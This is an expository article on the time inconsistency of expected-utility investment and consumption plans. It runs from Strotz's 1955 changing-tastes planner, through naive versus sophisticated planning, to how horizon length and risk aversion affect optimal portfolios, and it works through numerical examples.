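# Dynamic inconsistency of expected-utility investment plans when the horizon or risk aversion changes

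## What makes an investment plan consistent or inconsistent

An investment plan is dynamically inconsistent, or time-inconsistent, when an investor who thought it was best at the start would later prefer a different one. The economist Robert Strotz described this problem in 1955 for a planner whose tastes change. Standard portfolio theory avoids it by assuming that the investor cares about wealth on one fixed date and judges that wealth by one unchanging utility function. Real investors may violate both assumptions by retiring earlier or later than they intended, leaving money invested after the date they were saving for, or becoming more cautious over time.

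### The market and the investor

The usual model has two assets. A bond earns a certain interest rate r, and a stock has expected return μ and volatility σ, the standard deviation of its yearly return. Trading is self-financing: after the start the investor neither adds nor withdraws money, and pays for any stock by selling bonds. If a share π of wealth X is in the stock, wealth changes from instant to instant, as Larsen and Yu (2010), in *Horizon dependence of utility optimizers in incomplete models*, write it, by

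dX = rX dt + πX [(μ − r) dt + σ dB],

where dB is a random shock with mean zero. The whole of wealth earns the interest rate. The part in the stock earns the excess return μ − r on top, and carries the risk.

In the example used throughout, the investor starts with 100, the interest rate r is 2%, and the stock has an expected return μ of 7% and a volatility σ of 20%. The market price of risk, λ = (μ − r)/σ, is 0.25, so the stock's expected return exceeds the interest rate by 0.25 percentage points for each percentage point of volatility.

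The investor chooses π, now and at every later moment, to maximise the expected utility of terminal wealth, the portfolio's value on the planning date T (the horizon). The theory rests on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that anyone whose ranking of uncertain payoffs obeys certain axioms ranks those payoffs by the expected value of some utility function U. *Optimal investment for all time horizons and Martin boundary of space-time diffusions* (Nadtochiy and Tehranchi, 2013) lists the usual axioms as transitivity, continuity and independence. A risk-averse investor's U is concave, so a gain adds less utility than an equal loss takes away.

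The curvature of U determines how much risk the investor takes. Relative risk aversion, γ = −W U″(W)/U′(W), measures aversion to risks proportional to wealth W. It is constant for power utility, U(W) = W^(1−γ)/(1−γ), and equals 1 for logarithmic utility. Absolute risk aversion, α = −U″(W)/U′(W), measures aversion to risks of a fixed amount of money. It is constant for exponential utility, U(W) = −e^(−αW)/α.

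Utility has no natural unit, so plans are easier to compare by their certainty equivalents. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount the investor values as highly as the gamble. With γ = 2, power utility is −1/W, so an even chance of 80 or 120 has an expected utility of −1/96 and a certainty equivalent of 96. With γ = 4, the certainty equivalent is about 92.4.

For a constant share π, the certainty equivalent of terminal wealth grows at the yearly rate

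r + π(μ − r) − ½γπ²σ².

The last term is the penalty for risk. The rate is highest at π = (μ − r)/(γσ²). In *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, Merton (1969) found that no share that varies with time or wealth does better in this market. In the example, the investor with γ = 2 therefore keeps 62.5% in stock. The certainty equivalent after ten years is 142.8, compared with 135.0 for holding only stock and 122.1 for holding only the bond. If γ rises to 4, the best share falls to 31.25%.

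### Why a fixed date and a fixed utility function leave no regret

A tree with two yearly steps illustrates the argument. Each year the stock gains 27% or loses 13% with equal probability, so its return has a mean of 7% and a standard deviation of 20%. The bond earns 2% a year. The investor has γ = 2 and plans for the end of year two.

A plan in this tree consists of three numbers: the share a to hold in stock during year one, the share b for year two if the stock has risen, and the share c for year two if it has fallen. Expected utility at the start is

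E[U(W₂)] = ½ E[U(W₂) | rise] + ½ E[U(W₂) | fall].

Suppose (a, b, c) is the best plan, the stock rises, and the investor now finds another share b′ better than b. Switching to b′ raises expected utility after a rise and leaves expected utility after a fall unchanged, so it raises the average of the two. This means (a, b′, c) was already better than (a, b, c) on the first day, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out a better choice than c after a fall.

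The best plan has a = b = c = 66.9%, a little above the 62.5% of continuous trading because the steps are coarse. Its certainty equivalent at the start is 107.42. Wealth after a rise is 118.73. If the plan had called for selling all stock at that point, the investor's certainty equivalent there would be 121.10. Keeping 66.9% in stock would raise it to 123.05, so the investor would want to depart from the plan. But the plan with the sale was already worse than the best plan at the start, with a certainty equivalent of only 106.67.

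The same reasoning holds with more steps, because conditional expectations average back to the original one: E₀[U(W_T)] = E₀[E_t[U(W_T)]] for any date t in between. The general result is Bellman's principle of optimality. Björk and Murgoci (2008), in *A Theory of Time Inconsistent Optimal Control*, state it as follows: the best action for a later date s and wealth y is the same whether the investor computes it at date t or at some date τ between t and s. Vigna (2021), in *Tail optimality and preferences consistency for intertemporal optimization problems*, shows that for an expected-utility problem over a fixed period, what remains of the plan from any later date, which she calls the continuation plan, is optimal from that date at every level of wealth.

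The proof assumes that the investor judges each branch by an expectation, so that an improvement in one branch improves the whole plan. Some popular criteria lack this property, such as expected wealth minus a penalty for variance. Variance seen from the start is the average of the variances that remain at the nodes plus the variance of the nodes' expected values. A smaller holding after a rise can reduce the second part. This benefits the investor on the first day but not once the node has been reached, so the investor can be inconsistent even if the horizon and the criterion stay the same. Under expected utility, inconsistency must have another source, such as a change in the horizon or in risk aversion.

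### Regret and disappointment

Nadtochiy and Tehranchi explain time-consistency by saying that the investor "does not regret" past decisions. Regret here means that the investor later wishes they had held something different, judging the decision only by what they could have known when they made it. Wishing that the market had moved differently, as every investor sometimes does, doesn't count.

Suppose the stock falls in year one, leaving the investor with 91.96 instead of the 102 they would have had in the bond. The result is disappointing, but the investor does not regret the choice in the sense used here, because with the same odds and utility function they would again put 66.9% in stock for year one.

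Now suppose the stock rises, taking wealth to 118.73, while the investor's γ goes from 2 to 4. The investor is now more cautious and, despite the gain, thinks the holding was too large. With γ = 4, holding 66.9% in stock in year one had a certainty equivalent of 102.03, hardly more than the bond, while holding 33.0% would have given 102.81.

### Three reasons to trade, two of them troublesome

An investor may depart from yesterday's holdings because of news, because the date has moved, or because the utility function has changed.

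News that the plan allowed for does no harm. A plan is a rule that assigns an action to each date and each level of wealth, not a fixed list of purchases. After a rise the two-year investor has 84.97 in stock, the rule calls for 79.43, and the investor sells 5.54. After a fall the rule calls for buying 3.32. An onlooker might think that the investor had second thoughts, when both trades belonged to the plan from the first day. (An investor who meets something to which the model gave no probability at all has a wrong model, which is a different difficulty.)

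Changing the horizon can make a plan inconsistent, because the proof compared the two selves on the same quantity, wealth at the end of year two. If the investor decides after one year to go on until year five, the later self cares about wealth at the end of year five instead. This need not change the portfolio, and in the example it does not, because Merton's share depends on neither T nor wealth. It does change the portfolio of an investor who, planning for a far date, holds some stock as a hedge against worse prospects later. Larsen and Yu compare a plan for date T, stopped at an earlier date K, with the plan made for K. The stopped plan never does better, and it typically does strictly worse for investors who are not myopic, meaning that they look beyond the next instant when choosing their holdings.

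Extending the horizon can also change the optimal plan. *Ramsey Rule with Progressive Utility in Long Term Yield Curves Modeling* (2014) compares an investor who plans to T and then reinvests until a later date with one who plans for the later date from the start. In this setting, which includes consumption along the way, the two strategies generally differ. Nadtochiy and Tehranchi note that, for an arbitrary initial utility function, there may be no utility function for the later date that keeps the strategy up to T optimal.

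Berton, De Donno and Maggis (2026) point out in *On consistency of optimal portfolio choice for state-dependent exponential utilities* that inconsistency across horizons matters little to an investor who cannot change the end date. But they think investors often start with a short horizon, look at how the portfolio has done, and then either stop or extend the horizon.

A changed utility function breaks the proof more directly. The self at the node no longer maximises the quantity whose average the earlier self maximised. In the tree, a rise of γ from 2 to 4 at the end of year one has these effects:

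| After year one | Wealth | Stock before trading | Stock wanted, γ still 2 | Stock wanted, γ now 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock rose | 118.73 | 84.97 | 79.43 | 39.24 |
| Stock fell | 91.96 | 58.21 | 61.53 | 30.39 |

After a fall the original plan calls for buying 3.32 of stock, and the more cautious investor sells 27.81 instead.

Delong gives the same explanation for exponential utility. The problem is time-consistent if the coefficient of risk aversion is constant, but becomes inconsistent if the coefficient changes over time and depends on the investor's wealth, which he considers the more reasonable assumption. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo (2026), in *Here, there and everywhere*, explain more generally that each future self adjusts a parameter of the criterion, such as risk aversion, to its current situation, and so faces a different objective even though the market's behavior has not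 changed.

A plan can remain consistent even when the horizon or risk aversion varies. Suppose the investor knows from the start that there is a one-in-four chance of needing the money after one year, whatever the market does, and weights each possible date by its probability. The uncertain date is then part of a single objective, the conditional expectations still average to the original expectation, and learning the date gives the investor no reason to regret the plan. Similarly, an investor may decide at the outset to value final wealth more cautiously in a recession. That is one utility function with the state of the economy as an extra argument, and later selves agree with it. Inconsistency requires two selves who rank the same final wealth differently in the same circumstances. *Who Are I*, a survey of the field by He and Zhou (2021), gives essentially the same condition. The classical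 problem is consistent because its payoff functions do not depend on the date and state at which the investor evaluates the plan, and because expectations enter linearly.

### Two meanings of "consistent"

Authors use the word for two properties, and a plan can have one without the other.

A plan for a given date is consistent in Bellman's sense if its continuation stays optimal for that same date. The tree argument shows that an expected-utility investor with a fixed date and a fixed utility function has a consistent optimal plan in any market.

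Berton and colleagues use a different definition, adapted from Kydland and Prescott (1977). They compare plans made for two dates, s and a later t, and call the plans consistent if they coincide over the period they share. To test this, they calculate what it would cost at date s to secure, by trading, the terminal wealth that the longer plan aims for. If this cost always equals the wealth that the shorter plan has produced by s, the investor can switch from the shorter plan to the longer one without adding or removing money. If the shorter plan has produced less, the investor cannot afford the longer plan's optimal payoff.

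The example passes the test. After a rise in year one, the two-year investor will end with 140.96 if the stock rises again and 109.19 if it falls. We price this payoff with the pricing measure, the adjusted probabilities under which the stock is expected to earn the interest rate. These are 0.375 for a rise and 0.625 for a fall. The cost is (0.375 × 140.96 + 0.625 × 109.19)/1.02 = 118.73, the same amount that an investor who had planned for one year would own.

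Whether the plans agree depends on the market. With power or exponential utility, they can disagree when the market price of risk varies randomly, even though each plan on its own satisfies Bellman's principle. Logarithmic utility is an exception, which Berton and colleagues find to be consistent across dates in their model without any such restriction on the market price of risk. *Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents* (2021) reaches a similar result for a planner who invests on behalf of several people. With logarithmic utility, the best decisions do not depend on T, and a planner who can bind later selves to the plan does no better than one who must anticipate their choices.

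## Strotz's planner whose tastes change, 1955 to 1973

The choice between binding one's later selves and anticipating what they will do goes back to Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. Unlike an investor, the planner in that paper owns a stock of goods that earns no return, and decides how fast to consume it before a fixed final date T. The planner faces no uncertainty, because Strotz thought that risk "would only clutter up the analysis". They can still disagree with their later selves because of how they weigh near pleasures against distant ones.

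### Weights that depend on distance from today

At date τ the planner ranks paths of consumption by

Φ_τ = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) u(C(t), t) dt,

where C(t) is consumption at date t, u is the utility it gives at that date, and λ is a weight that depends only on how far the date lies from τ, with λ(0) = 1. The calendar date can matter too, but only through u. Strotz's example is the pleasure of drinking champagne on September 26. If he values that day because it is his birthday, the value is the same a year ahead as a week ahead. If he values it because it is close, the value rises as the day approaches.

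Seen from date 0, the best plan uses up the stock and satisfies

λ(t) · u_C(C(t), t) = constant,

where u_C is marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. If weighted marginal utility were higher at one date than at another, the planner could gain by moving some consumption to the first from the second.

At a later date τ the planner applies the weights λ(t − τ) to what remains of the stock. The old plan is still best only if the old and new weights are proportional over all the remaining dates. In terms of rates of change, this means

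λ′(t)/λ(t) = λ′(t − τ)/λ(t − τ).

The equation must hold for every τ, so the weight must fall at the same percentage rate at every distance, which gives λ(t) = kᵗ. Strotz called this the harmony case. With these weights, the planner gives 1957 the same importance relative to 1958 in 1956 as in 1957, so a planner who divides consumption between those two years in 1956 will keep that division in 1957. With any other weights, the planner will generally want to revise the plan.

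Consistency requires a constant discount rate only because Strotz's weights depend solely on the distance between the planning date and the future date. In *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, Tyson (2007) allows a general weight δ(s, t), which the planner at date t attaches to date s. Plans are then consistent exactly when δ(s, t) = σ(s)/σ(t) for some function σ. The function can have any shape, because the ratio between the weights on two future dates is the same at every planning date.

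### Three planners and a stock of 210

Suppose a planner with logarithmic utility has a stock of 210 to consume over three dates. The planner gives weight 1 to today, 0.6 to the next date and 0.5 to the date after that. The marginal utility of ln C is 1/C, so the best plan makes consumption at each date proportional to its weight. The weights add up to 2.1, so at date 1 the planner intends to consume 100, 60 and 50.

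At date 2 the planner has 110 left. Date 2 now has weight 1 and date 3 has weight 0.6, so they prefer to consume 110/1.6 = 68.75 at once and leave 41.25 for date 3. At date 1 they valued date 3 at 83% of date 2 (0.5/0.6), but now they value it at 60%, even though they have learned nothing new about the stock or their own tastes.

A naive planner does not foresee this. They adopt the best plan at each date, expect to keep to it, and end up consuming 100, 68.75 and 41.25. Strotz called such a person a "spendthrift".

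A planner who foresees the revision has two possible responses. One is precommitment, which means preventing the later self from departing from the plan or penalizing any departure. Strotz saw it in insurance policies and in Christmas Clubs, savings schemes whose low returns are otherwise hard to justify. He drew his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest from being paid sooner. In the example, the planner at date 1 would give up to 1.45 of the 210 to hold the later self to the original division.

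Strotz thought people do not bind themselves more often because they are uncertain about what they will want and what opportunities they will have, so they also pay to keep their options open. He also doubted that anyone could say whose wishes should prevail, since he regarded a person over time as "an infinity of individuals". He compared the problem to a family of brothers in which the oldest divides the income of an estate, knowing that he will die within the year and that the next brother, who has his own favorites, will take over. He tentatively thought people could be trusted to bind themselves for periods that start a couple of years ahead, but he worried about commitments that bring pleasure now and burdens later.

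The other response, which Strotz called consistent planning, is to look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". The person who does this is the sophisticated planner. To find the plan, they start from the end. The self at date 2 will consume five eighths of whatever is left, R, and leave three eighths. The self at date 1 therefore chooses C₁ to maximise

ln C₁ + 0.6 ln(5R/8) + 0.5 ln(3R/8) = ln C₁ + 1.1 ln R + constant, with R = 210 − C₁.

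How the later self divides the remainder affects only the constant, which does not depend on C₁. The best choice is 210/2.1 = 100, and consumption is again 100, 68.75 and 41.25, so foresight makes no difference. Robert Pollak discovered this coincidence for logarithmic utility and published it in *Consistent Planning* (1968).

### Strotz's formula and Pollak's correction

Strotz had given a different formula for the sophisticated planner. He argued that the planner should replace the true weights by kᵗ, with k chosen so that both sets of weights fall at the same rate at distance zero. A counterpart in the example keeps the weight of 0.6 for one date ahead and uses 0.36 for two dates ahead. The planner then consumes 107.14, 64.29 and 38.57. The self at date 2 would carry this plan out, since 38.57 is 0.6 times 64.29. But among the plans that the self at date 2 would carry out, the self at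 date 1 prefers one that starts with 100. Using Strotz's formula instead lowers that self's utility as much as losing 0.49 units of the stock would.

Strotz's error was to let the self at date τ, in his derivation, only rearrange consumption within a brief interval while the total for that interval stays fixed. That self therefore never considers leaving more or less for later.

Pollak instead worked backward, as Encarnacion describes in *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem*. Pollak allowed a finite number of decision dates. He found the path that the last self prefers for each stock it might inherit, then the path that the previous self prefers given that response, and so on back to the start. He then let the number of decision dates grow without limit. With logarithmic utility, this gives the naive path, which differs from Strotz's, and Pollak concluded that Strotz's path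 was wrong. Strotz apparently accepted the criticism.

Encarnacion did not think Pollak had settled the matter, because Pollak assumed that his procedure converges to a path. Encarnacion proposed keeping Strotz's idea of weights kᵗ but choosing k to preserve the original balance between today and the whole future. In the example this gives k = 0.66 and consumption of 100, 66.19 and 43.81. But a self at date 2 who still has the old weights would consume 68.75 instead of 66.19, so the proposal works only for a person who has adopted the new weights or can enforce them.

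The coincidence of the naive and sophisticated plans depends on logarithmic utility. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, extend Pollak's comparison to power utility, for any number of dates and any positive weights. If the selves disagree, the sophisticated planner saves a larger share of wealth than the naive one when γ is above 1, and a smaller share when γ is below 1. Since there is no risk here, γ measures how strongly the planner dislikes uneven consumption over time. With the weights and stock of the example, the two planners consume these amounts at date 1:

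| γ | Naive planner | Sophisticated planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 130.43 | 131.61 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 2 | 84.62 | 84.45 |

The sophisticated planner knows that the next self will divide the remainder badly by today's standards. This affects today's choice as if the remainder shrank by a fixed percentage. When γ is above 1, the planner leaves more to make up for the loss. When γ is below 1, the planner consumes more now because saving seems less worthwhile. At γ = 1 the two effects cancel.

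### Successive selves as players in a game

In *On the Existence of a Consistent Course of Action when Tastes are Changing*, Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari (1973) found that Strotz's best consistent plan may not exist. They instead treated the self at each date as a separate player and looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. In *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) give a four-date version of Peleg and Yaari's example, in which each self values all later consumption half as much as its own.

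The self at date 1 picks a number x between 0.4 and 0.8 and consumes 1 − x. The self at date 2 then consumes either 0.4 or 1. If it consumes 0.4, consumption is 1 at both date 3 and date 4. If it consumes 1, the self at date 3 chooses between consuming x, which leaves nothing for date 4, and consuming nothing, which leaves 1 for date 4.

The date-3 self values waiting at 0.5, so it takes x if x is above 0.5 and waits if x is below.

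At date 2, consuming 0.4 is worth 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. If x is between 0.5 and 0.8, consuming 1 is worth 1 + x/2, which is less than 1.4, so the self consumes 0.4. If x is below 0.5, consuming 1 is worth 1.5, so the self consumes 1.

The self at date 1 therefore gets 2.2 − x if x is above 0.5 and 2 − x if x is below 0.5. It wants x to be just above 0.5, where it gets almost 1.7. At exactly 0.5 the self at date 3 is indifferent, and under Strotz's approach it breaks the tie in favor of the self at date 2. The self at date 3 then waits, the self at date 2 consumes 1, and the self at date 1 gets only 1.5. There is no best choice, because for any x above 0.5, a slightly smaller x that is still above 0.5 is better.

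The game has an equilibrium if the self at date 3 takes x at the tie. The self at date 2 then prefers 0.4, and the self at date 1 can choose 0.5 and get 1.7. In other problems the tie has to be broken the other way. Peleg and Yaari therefore let a self's behavior depend on the options that earlier selves faced as well as on what they consumed. Gul and Pesendorfer object that this often makes behavior jump when the options change slightly, which defeats the purpose of treating consumption as continuous.

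They also prove that whenever consumption can take any value in a range and successive selves disagree even over small stakes, some decision problems with more than three dates have no best consistent plan. If the planner has only finitely many options, a best consistent plan always exists. Goldman's *Consistent Plans* (1980) gives sufficient conditions for an equilibrium to exist, and Ekeland and Lazrak (2006), in *Being serious about non-commitment*, characterise equilibria for a planner who decides continuously.

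### Revised plans that look like one person's steady taste

An observer who sees only consumption may be unable to tell that a planner's tastes have changed. In the example, someone with the unchanging utility function

ln C₁ + 0.6875 ln C₂ + 0.4125 ln C₃

consumes 100, 68.75 and 41.25 and never wants to revise. The weights belong to the calendar dates, so this person satisfies Tyson's condition. Donaldson and Selden (1981), in *A Note on the Recoverability and Uniqueness of Changing Tastes*, used an example of this type to argue that demand alone cannot in general reveal whether a person is naive or sophisticated, or even whether their tastes have changed.

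Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, call a plan effectively consistent if the naive and sophisticated planners make the same choices at all prices and levels of wealth, and one unchanging utility function explains those choices. This can happen without logarithmic utility, for instance when consumption at date 1 enters the utility functions of the planner's earlier and later selves only through a common factor that multiplies consumption at dates 2 and 3. Spending at date 1 then does not depend on later prices or on how the later self divides the rest. Such a planner is also safe from money pumps, which are cycles of trades that let someone else drain their wealth.

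Revisions can be large even when choices are effectively consistent. In one of Selden and Wei's examples, the self at date 1 has the utility function (C₁C₂)^¼ + (C₁C₃)^½, and the self at date 2 cares equally about dates 2 and 3. With a stock of 210 and equal prices, the planner consumes 105 at date 1 and intends to consume 1.85 at date 2 and 103.15 at date 3. The self at date 2 instead consumes 52.5 and leaves 52.5 for date 3. A single utility function still explains the actual consumption of 105, 52.5 and 52.5.

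Offering planners a chance to commit can show whether they are naive or sophisticated when their consumption does not. Gul and Pesendorfer start from a person's choices among sets of options. Someone who prefers a smaller set to a larger one shows that they expect to choose badly, by today's standards, from the larger one. In the example with 210, the sophisticated planner would pay up to 1.45 for a binding plan, while the naive planner would pay nothing because they already expect to keep to the plan. Tyson complains that applied economists adopted sophistication as the standard assumption with little argument, and thinks experiments and data should decide between the two assumptions.

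### What carries over to risky investment

Strotz's source of inconsistency does not affect an investor who cares only about terminal wealth. With one payoff date, the weight λ(T − τ) multiplies the expected utility of every strategy by the same number, so it cannot change their ranking. The weights matter if the investor also consumes before T or divides money between several dates.

Changes in risk aversion, by contrast, make the two selves disagree about terminal wealth only when there is risk. Power utility ranks sure amounts of wealth in the same order whether γ is 2 or 4. But given a choice between a sure 94 and the earlier gamble on 80 or 120, the self with γ = 2 takes the gamble and the self with γ = 4 takes the 94. Under expected utility, two selves agree about all gambles only if one utility function is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

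The same three kinds of planner appear when risk aversion changes. Suppose that in the two-year tree of the previous section, γ rises from 2 to 4 after year one, whatever the stock does. The precommitted planner holds 66.9% in stock in both years. The naive planner holds 66.9% in year one and 33.0% in year two. The sophisticated planner does the same as the naive one, for a reason much like the one behind Pollak's result. With power utility and independent yearly returns, expected utility is the product of a factor for each year, and the higher γ changes only the factor for year two, so the best choice for year one stays the same. The naive and sophisticated planners differ if γ rises only after the stock falls. The sophisticated planner then knows that money in that branch will be invested too cautiously by today's standards, and holds slightly less stock in year one, 66.4%.

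Groneck and colleagues show when Pollak's result holds for a person who both consumes and invests. If returns are random but independent over time and future wages are certain, the naive and sophisticated planners put the same share of total wealth, including the value of those wages, into stock. With logarithmic utility they also consume the same amount. Random wages can make their choices differ even with logarithmic utility. In a model with three dates, their choices agree if only the wage at date 2 is random, but differ if the wage at date 3 is random. In the latter case, the share of wealth consumed at date 2 depends on how much was saved at date 1, and only the sophisticated planner takes this into account when deciding how much to save.

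## When a longer or shorter horizon changes the best portfolio, 1968 to 2026

An investor who changes horizon has reason to regret earlier choices only if the new horizon would have called for different holdings from the start. Financial advisers usually assume that it would, and tell people with many years ahead of them to hold more stock. *Age Dependent Portfolio Selection* (Yoo, 1994) compares this advice with the conditions under which, in economic theory, age does not affect the best portfolio. Jan Mossin (1968), Paul Samuelson (1969) and Robert Merton (1969) worked out those conditions.

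### Why the horizon drops out under power utility

Suppose that yearly returns are independent and that the investor has power utility. Let G(π) be the factor by which wealth grows in a year with a share π in stock. An investor who enters the last year with wealth W chooses π to maximise

E[(W·G(π))^(1−γ)/(1−γ)] = W^(1−γ)/(1−γ) · E[G(π)^(1−γ)].

Wealth enters expected utility only as a multiplier, so the best share is the same for rich and poor investors. With that share, the expected utility of entering the last year with wealth W is A·W^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where A is a positive constant. This is the original utility function multiplied by A, which does not change any choice, so the investor faces the same problem in every earlier year. In the two-step tree of the first section, the best share is 66.9% in each year, and it would be the same with twenty steps.

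Samuelson proved this theorem for investors who trade at fixed intervals. In his paper of 1969 Merton confirmed it for continuous trading, by a method that also helps to show when the horizon does matter. Let V(t, W) be the highest expected utility that an investor with wealth W at date t can reach. The best plan satisfies

0 = V_t + max over π of { [r + π(μ − r)] W V_W + ½π²σ²W² V_WW },

where the subscripts denote derivatives. The part in braces is the expected gain in V from the growth of wealth, less the loss from risk. Maximising it gives the amount of money in stock:

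πW = (μ − r)/σ² × (−V_W/V_WW).

The last factor is the absolute risk tolerance of V, the reciprocal of its absolute risk aversion. In the example (μ − r)/σ² is 1.25, so the investor holds 1.25 units of stock for each unit of risk tolerance. The horizon can affect the portfolio only through the risk tolerance of V.

With power utility, the solution has the form V = f(t)·W^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where

f(t) = exp[(1 − γ)(r + λ²/(2γ))(T − t)].

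The horizon appears in f, but f cancels when V_W is divided by V_WW, so risk tolerance is W/γ at every date. With wealth of 100 and γ = 2, risk tolerance is 50 and the investor holds 62.5 in stock.

An investor who aims at year 10 and then decides to continue until year 20 loses nothing, because both plans require holding 62.5% in stock throughout. The certainty equivalent for year 20 is 203.9 whether the investor chose that date at the start or in year 10.

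The conclusion surprised many people because it implies that investors should not become more cautious as retirement approaches. The conclusion depends on the choice of utility function. Merton remarked in a footnote that age would have systematic effects if the utility of wealth at the final date did not belong to the power family.

### Fixed sums of money at the planning date

Exponential utility is the simplest case in which the horizon matters. Take α = 0.04, which makes the investor as cautious at a wealth of 100 as one with γ = 4. The solution is now

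V = −(1/α)·exp[−α e^(r(T−t)) W − ½λ²(T − t)],

and its risk tolerance is e^(−r(T−t))/α. The investor holds 31.25·e^(−r(T−t)) in stock, which is 25.6 for a horizon of ten years and 20.9 for a horizon of twenty. The longer horizon cuts the holding by 18%.

The reason is that this investor wants to bear a risk of a certain size in money at date T. Gains and losses made today grow with interest until then, so the further away T is, the smaller today's bet has to be.

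The effect disappears if the investor measures wealth in discounted money, multiplying a sum at date t by e^(−rt). The discounted stock holding is then 31.25 at every horizon. Both conventions are valid, but an investor with a fixed target in future money has a different problem from one whose target grows with the interest rate.

A minimum level of wealth works in the opposite direction. Suppose the investor must have at least 80 at date T, and has power utility with γ = 2 for whatever exceeds that. The investor can guarantee the 80 by putting 80·e^(−rT) in bonds, and then invests the rest as Merton prescribes, with 62.5% in stock:

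stock holding = 0.625 × (100 − 80·e^(−rT)).

With ten years to go, the guarantee costs 65.5 and the investor holds 21.6 in stock. With twenty years to go, the guarantee costs 53.6 and the investor holds 29.0 in stock.

In both cases, an investor who aims at year 10 and later extends to year 20 has held the wrong portfolio for ten years. With exponential utility, the investor holds e^0.2 = 1.22 times as much stock during those years as the twenty-year plan requires. This lowers the certainty equivalent by λ²/(2α) × 0.22² = 0.038 a year, or 0.38 over ten years in year-20 money, which is worth 0.26 today. For the investor with a floor, the cost is 0.46.

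| Utility of terminal wealth | Stock held today, T = 10 | Stock held today, T = 20 | Cost today of aiming at year 10, then extending to year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, γ = 2 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 0 |
| Exponential, α = 0.04 | 25.6 | 20.9 | 0.26 |
| Power above a floor of 80, γ = 2 | 21.6 | 29.0 | 0.46 |

The portfolios differ noticeably, but the regret is less than half a percent of initial wealth. The certainty equivalent is flat near its maximum, so small errors in a holding reduce it only slightly.

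### Which investors should take more risk when young

Gollier and Zeckhauser (2002), in *Horizon Length and Portfolio Risk*, looked for a general condition. They compared a "young" investor with two periods to invest and an "old" investor with one. The two have the same wealth and utility function, and returns are independent. The market is complete, meaning investors can buy any pattern of payoffs across the possible outcomes.

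The young investor takes more risk in the first period if V, the value of having wealth with one period still to go, has a higher risk tolerance than U. Write ρ(W) = −U′(W)/U″(W) for the risk tolerance of U, and assume for now that the interest rate is zero. Let z be wealth at the start of the last period and W* the terminal wealth that the investor then chooses in each outcome. The best choice satisfies

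U′(W*) = κZ.

Here Z is an outcome's probability under the pricing measure Q divided by its actual probability, so money is expensive to buy in outcomes where Z is high. The number κ equals V′(z), the value of one more unit of wealth.

Differentiating with respect to z gives dW*/dz = −(κ′/κ)·ρ(W*). The chosen payoffs have to cost z, so E_Q[W*] = z, and therefore E_Q[dW*/dz] = 1. It follows that

risk tolerance of V at z = −κ/κ′ = E_Q[ρ(W*)].

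The investor's tolerance today is an average of the tolerances at the wealth levels they may reach. If ρ is convex, meaning it rises faster and faster with wealth, this average is at least ρ(z), and the young investor takes more risk. If ρ is concave, the young investor takes less risk, and if it is a straight line, the horizon has no effect.

Gollier and Zeckhauser give an example with U(W) = W + ln W, for which risk tolerance is ρ(W) = W² + W. An investor with wealth of 5 and one period left has a risk tolerance of 30. Suppose there is also a second period, in which a risky investment is equally likely to lose everything or earn a profit of twice the amount invested. The investor puts about 4.13 into it and ends with 0.87 or 13.26. Under the risk-neutral probabilities Q, the better outcome has a probability of one third, so today's risk tolerance is (1/3) × 189 + (2/3) × 1.6, or about 64.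 If stock offers only a small expected excess return in the first period, an investor with two periods left buys about twice as much of it as an investor with one.

A positive interest rate adds the effect seen with exponential utility, because interest magnifies today's gains and losses. For a utility function defined at all positive levels of wealth, the young investor takes more risk in every complete market if and only if absolute risk tolerance ρ is convex and ρ(0) = 0. Exponential utility does not meet the second condition because its risk tolerance is 1/α even at zero wealth.

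These conditions cover the older results. In *Optimal multiperiod portfolio policies*, Mossin (1968) asked when a myopic policy, which treats each period as if it were the last, is optimal. At a zero interest rate, such a policy is optimal if ρ is a straight line. At a positive rate, the line must also pass through the origin, which leaves only power and logarithmic utility. Nils Hakansson corrected some of Mossin's special cases in 1971, according to *The Mossin-Samuelson Model*, a chapter in the second volume of *Risk-Return Analysis*. A later proof in *The Myopic Property in Decision Models* gives the same two families of utility functions without assuming that the investor dislikes risk. It also shows that if returns are correlated over time, a myopic policy is optimal only for logarithmic utility.

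The result is weaker when the investor can trade only a bond and a stock with more than two possible returns. Concave absolute risk tolerance, ρ, still makes the young investor more cautious, but convex ρ no longer guarantees that the young investor takes more risk. Gollier and Zeckhauser construct a counterexample with ρ(W) = 1/W² and three possible returns. The young investor does take more risk if absolute risk aversion, 1/ρ, is concave.

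Nobody has measured the curvature of ρ directly. Gollier and Zeckhauser point out that stock holdings rise more than proportionally with wealth, which suggests a convex ρ, though fixed costs of entering the stock market could also explain this pattern. A concave ρ is attractive because it implies that adding an unrelated risk with a mean of zero makes a person more cautious about other risks. They leave the question open. They also mention a study of Italian households by Guiso, Jappelli and Terlizzese (1996), in which the young held the smallest proportion of risky assets and the share peaked at age 61. Advisers recommend the reverse, although young and old people differ in more than their horizon.

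### Does risk wash out over time?

Advisers often say that long-term investors can bear more risk because good and bad years offset each other, an idea called time diversification. From 1963 onwards, Samuelson argued that this misreads the law of large numbers. Under that law, the average yearly return becomes more predictable as the years accumulate, but final wealth depends on the sum of the logarithmic returns, which becomes less predictable.

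In the example, an investor with 62.5% in stock has a 28% chance of ending up behind the bond after ten years and a 20% chance after twenty. This makes stock look safer in the long run, but the possible loss grows. In the worst 1% of cases, the investor ends up with at least 50% less than the bond would have paid after ten years, and at least 56% less after twenty. For someone with constant relative risk aversion, the smaller chance of a loss and its greater size balance exactly.

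Samuelson's argument does not rule out every reason for holding more stock at long horizons. His 1989 paper "A Case at Last for Age-Phased Reduction in Equity" gives one, for an investor with a floor like the one above. Bodie, Merton and Samuelson (1992) gave another, that young people can work more if their investments do badly.

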